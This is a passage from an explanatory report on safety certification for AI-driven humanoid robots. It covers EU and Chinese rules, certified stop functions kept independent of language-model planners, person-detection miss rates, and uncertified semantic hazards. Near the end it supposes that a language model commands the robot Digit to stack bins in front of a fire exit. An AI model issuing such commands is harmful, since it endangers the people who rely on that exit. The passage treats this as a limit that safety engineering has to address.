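The regulation treats safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning as high-risk, and requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine them. When such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system.

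A language model that only chooses which bin to move doesn't ensure a safety function, so this rule wouldn't require a notified body to assess it. If the same model decided when the robot must stop for a person, the rule could apply. Digit 5's person detection is much closer to the second case. However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged.

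The law still requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the complete machine, including those from its autonomous behaviour. But the manufacturer can address the risk of an unreliable planner by adding a reliable way to stop the robot, without showing that the planner makes good decisions.

China is at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a consultation, running from 3 to 9 December, on whether to draft nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, the state news agency Xinhua reported (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ninth, on ethical design, would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots and each robot to have a code that nobody can alter.

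### What a certified stop leaves uncertified

Engineers can keep a certified stop separate from an uncertified language model by giving the stop its own sensors, its own processor and authority over the motors. The language model can send movement requests but can't prevent the stop from acting. In NVIDIA's forklift design, a small state machine on the safety island makes the final decision. An assessor can check all of its fixed states and rules, which nobody can do for a large language model. As with the Simplex architecture, the manufacturer can then replace the planner without redoing the safety case for the stop, as long as the robot's speed, reach and other limits stay the same.

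Keeping the stop function separate from the task software is harder in a walking robot than in an arm. An arm may need only a relay and a brake to stop, but a walking robot needs working motors and a controller that can keep it balanced until it is down. If that controller is part of the learned software that carries out the robot's tasks, the stop function is not fully independent of that software. The manufacturer must either certify the parts of the balance system needed to complete the stop or keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

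Person detection is a second weak point, since even a reliable stop is useless if nothing triggers it. PLd limits dangerous faults in the safety system, such as a failed circuit, but a vision model may overlook a crouching worker even when every component works. Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000. It would miss someone once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as PLd allows for dangerous failures. A fleet of 500 such robots would miss someone every two hours. Most of those misses would be harmless, because the person would keep clear or the robot would be standing still. But to match the PLd rate by detection alone, the detector could miss only one approach in ten million.

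Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, an emerging specification for AI in safety functions. The company wants it to require measured performance, detection of the AI's own failures and monitoring after deployment, because a model that passed its tests may do worse when conditions change. Koetsier (2026) similarly argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot does in ideal conditions, while safety depends on what it does in rare and messy ones. In the same piece, Erikk Cass of iMerit argues that robots need to learn from every unexpected situation and failure, and that a company earns trust by showing that its robots do.

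Even a stop that never failed and detected every person would not catch semantic hazards. If a language model commanded Digit to stack bins in front of a fire exit while nobody was there, the stop would not trigger. The model behind Gemini's proximity stop can recognise many such situations, but it has no safety rating.
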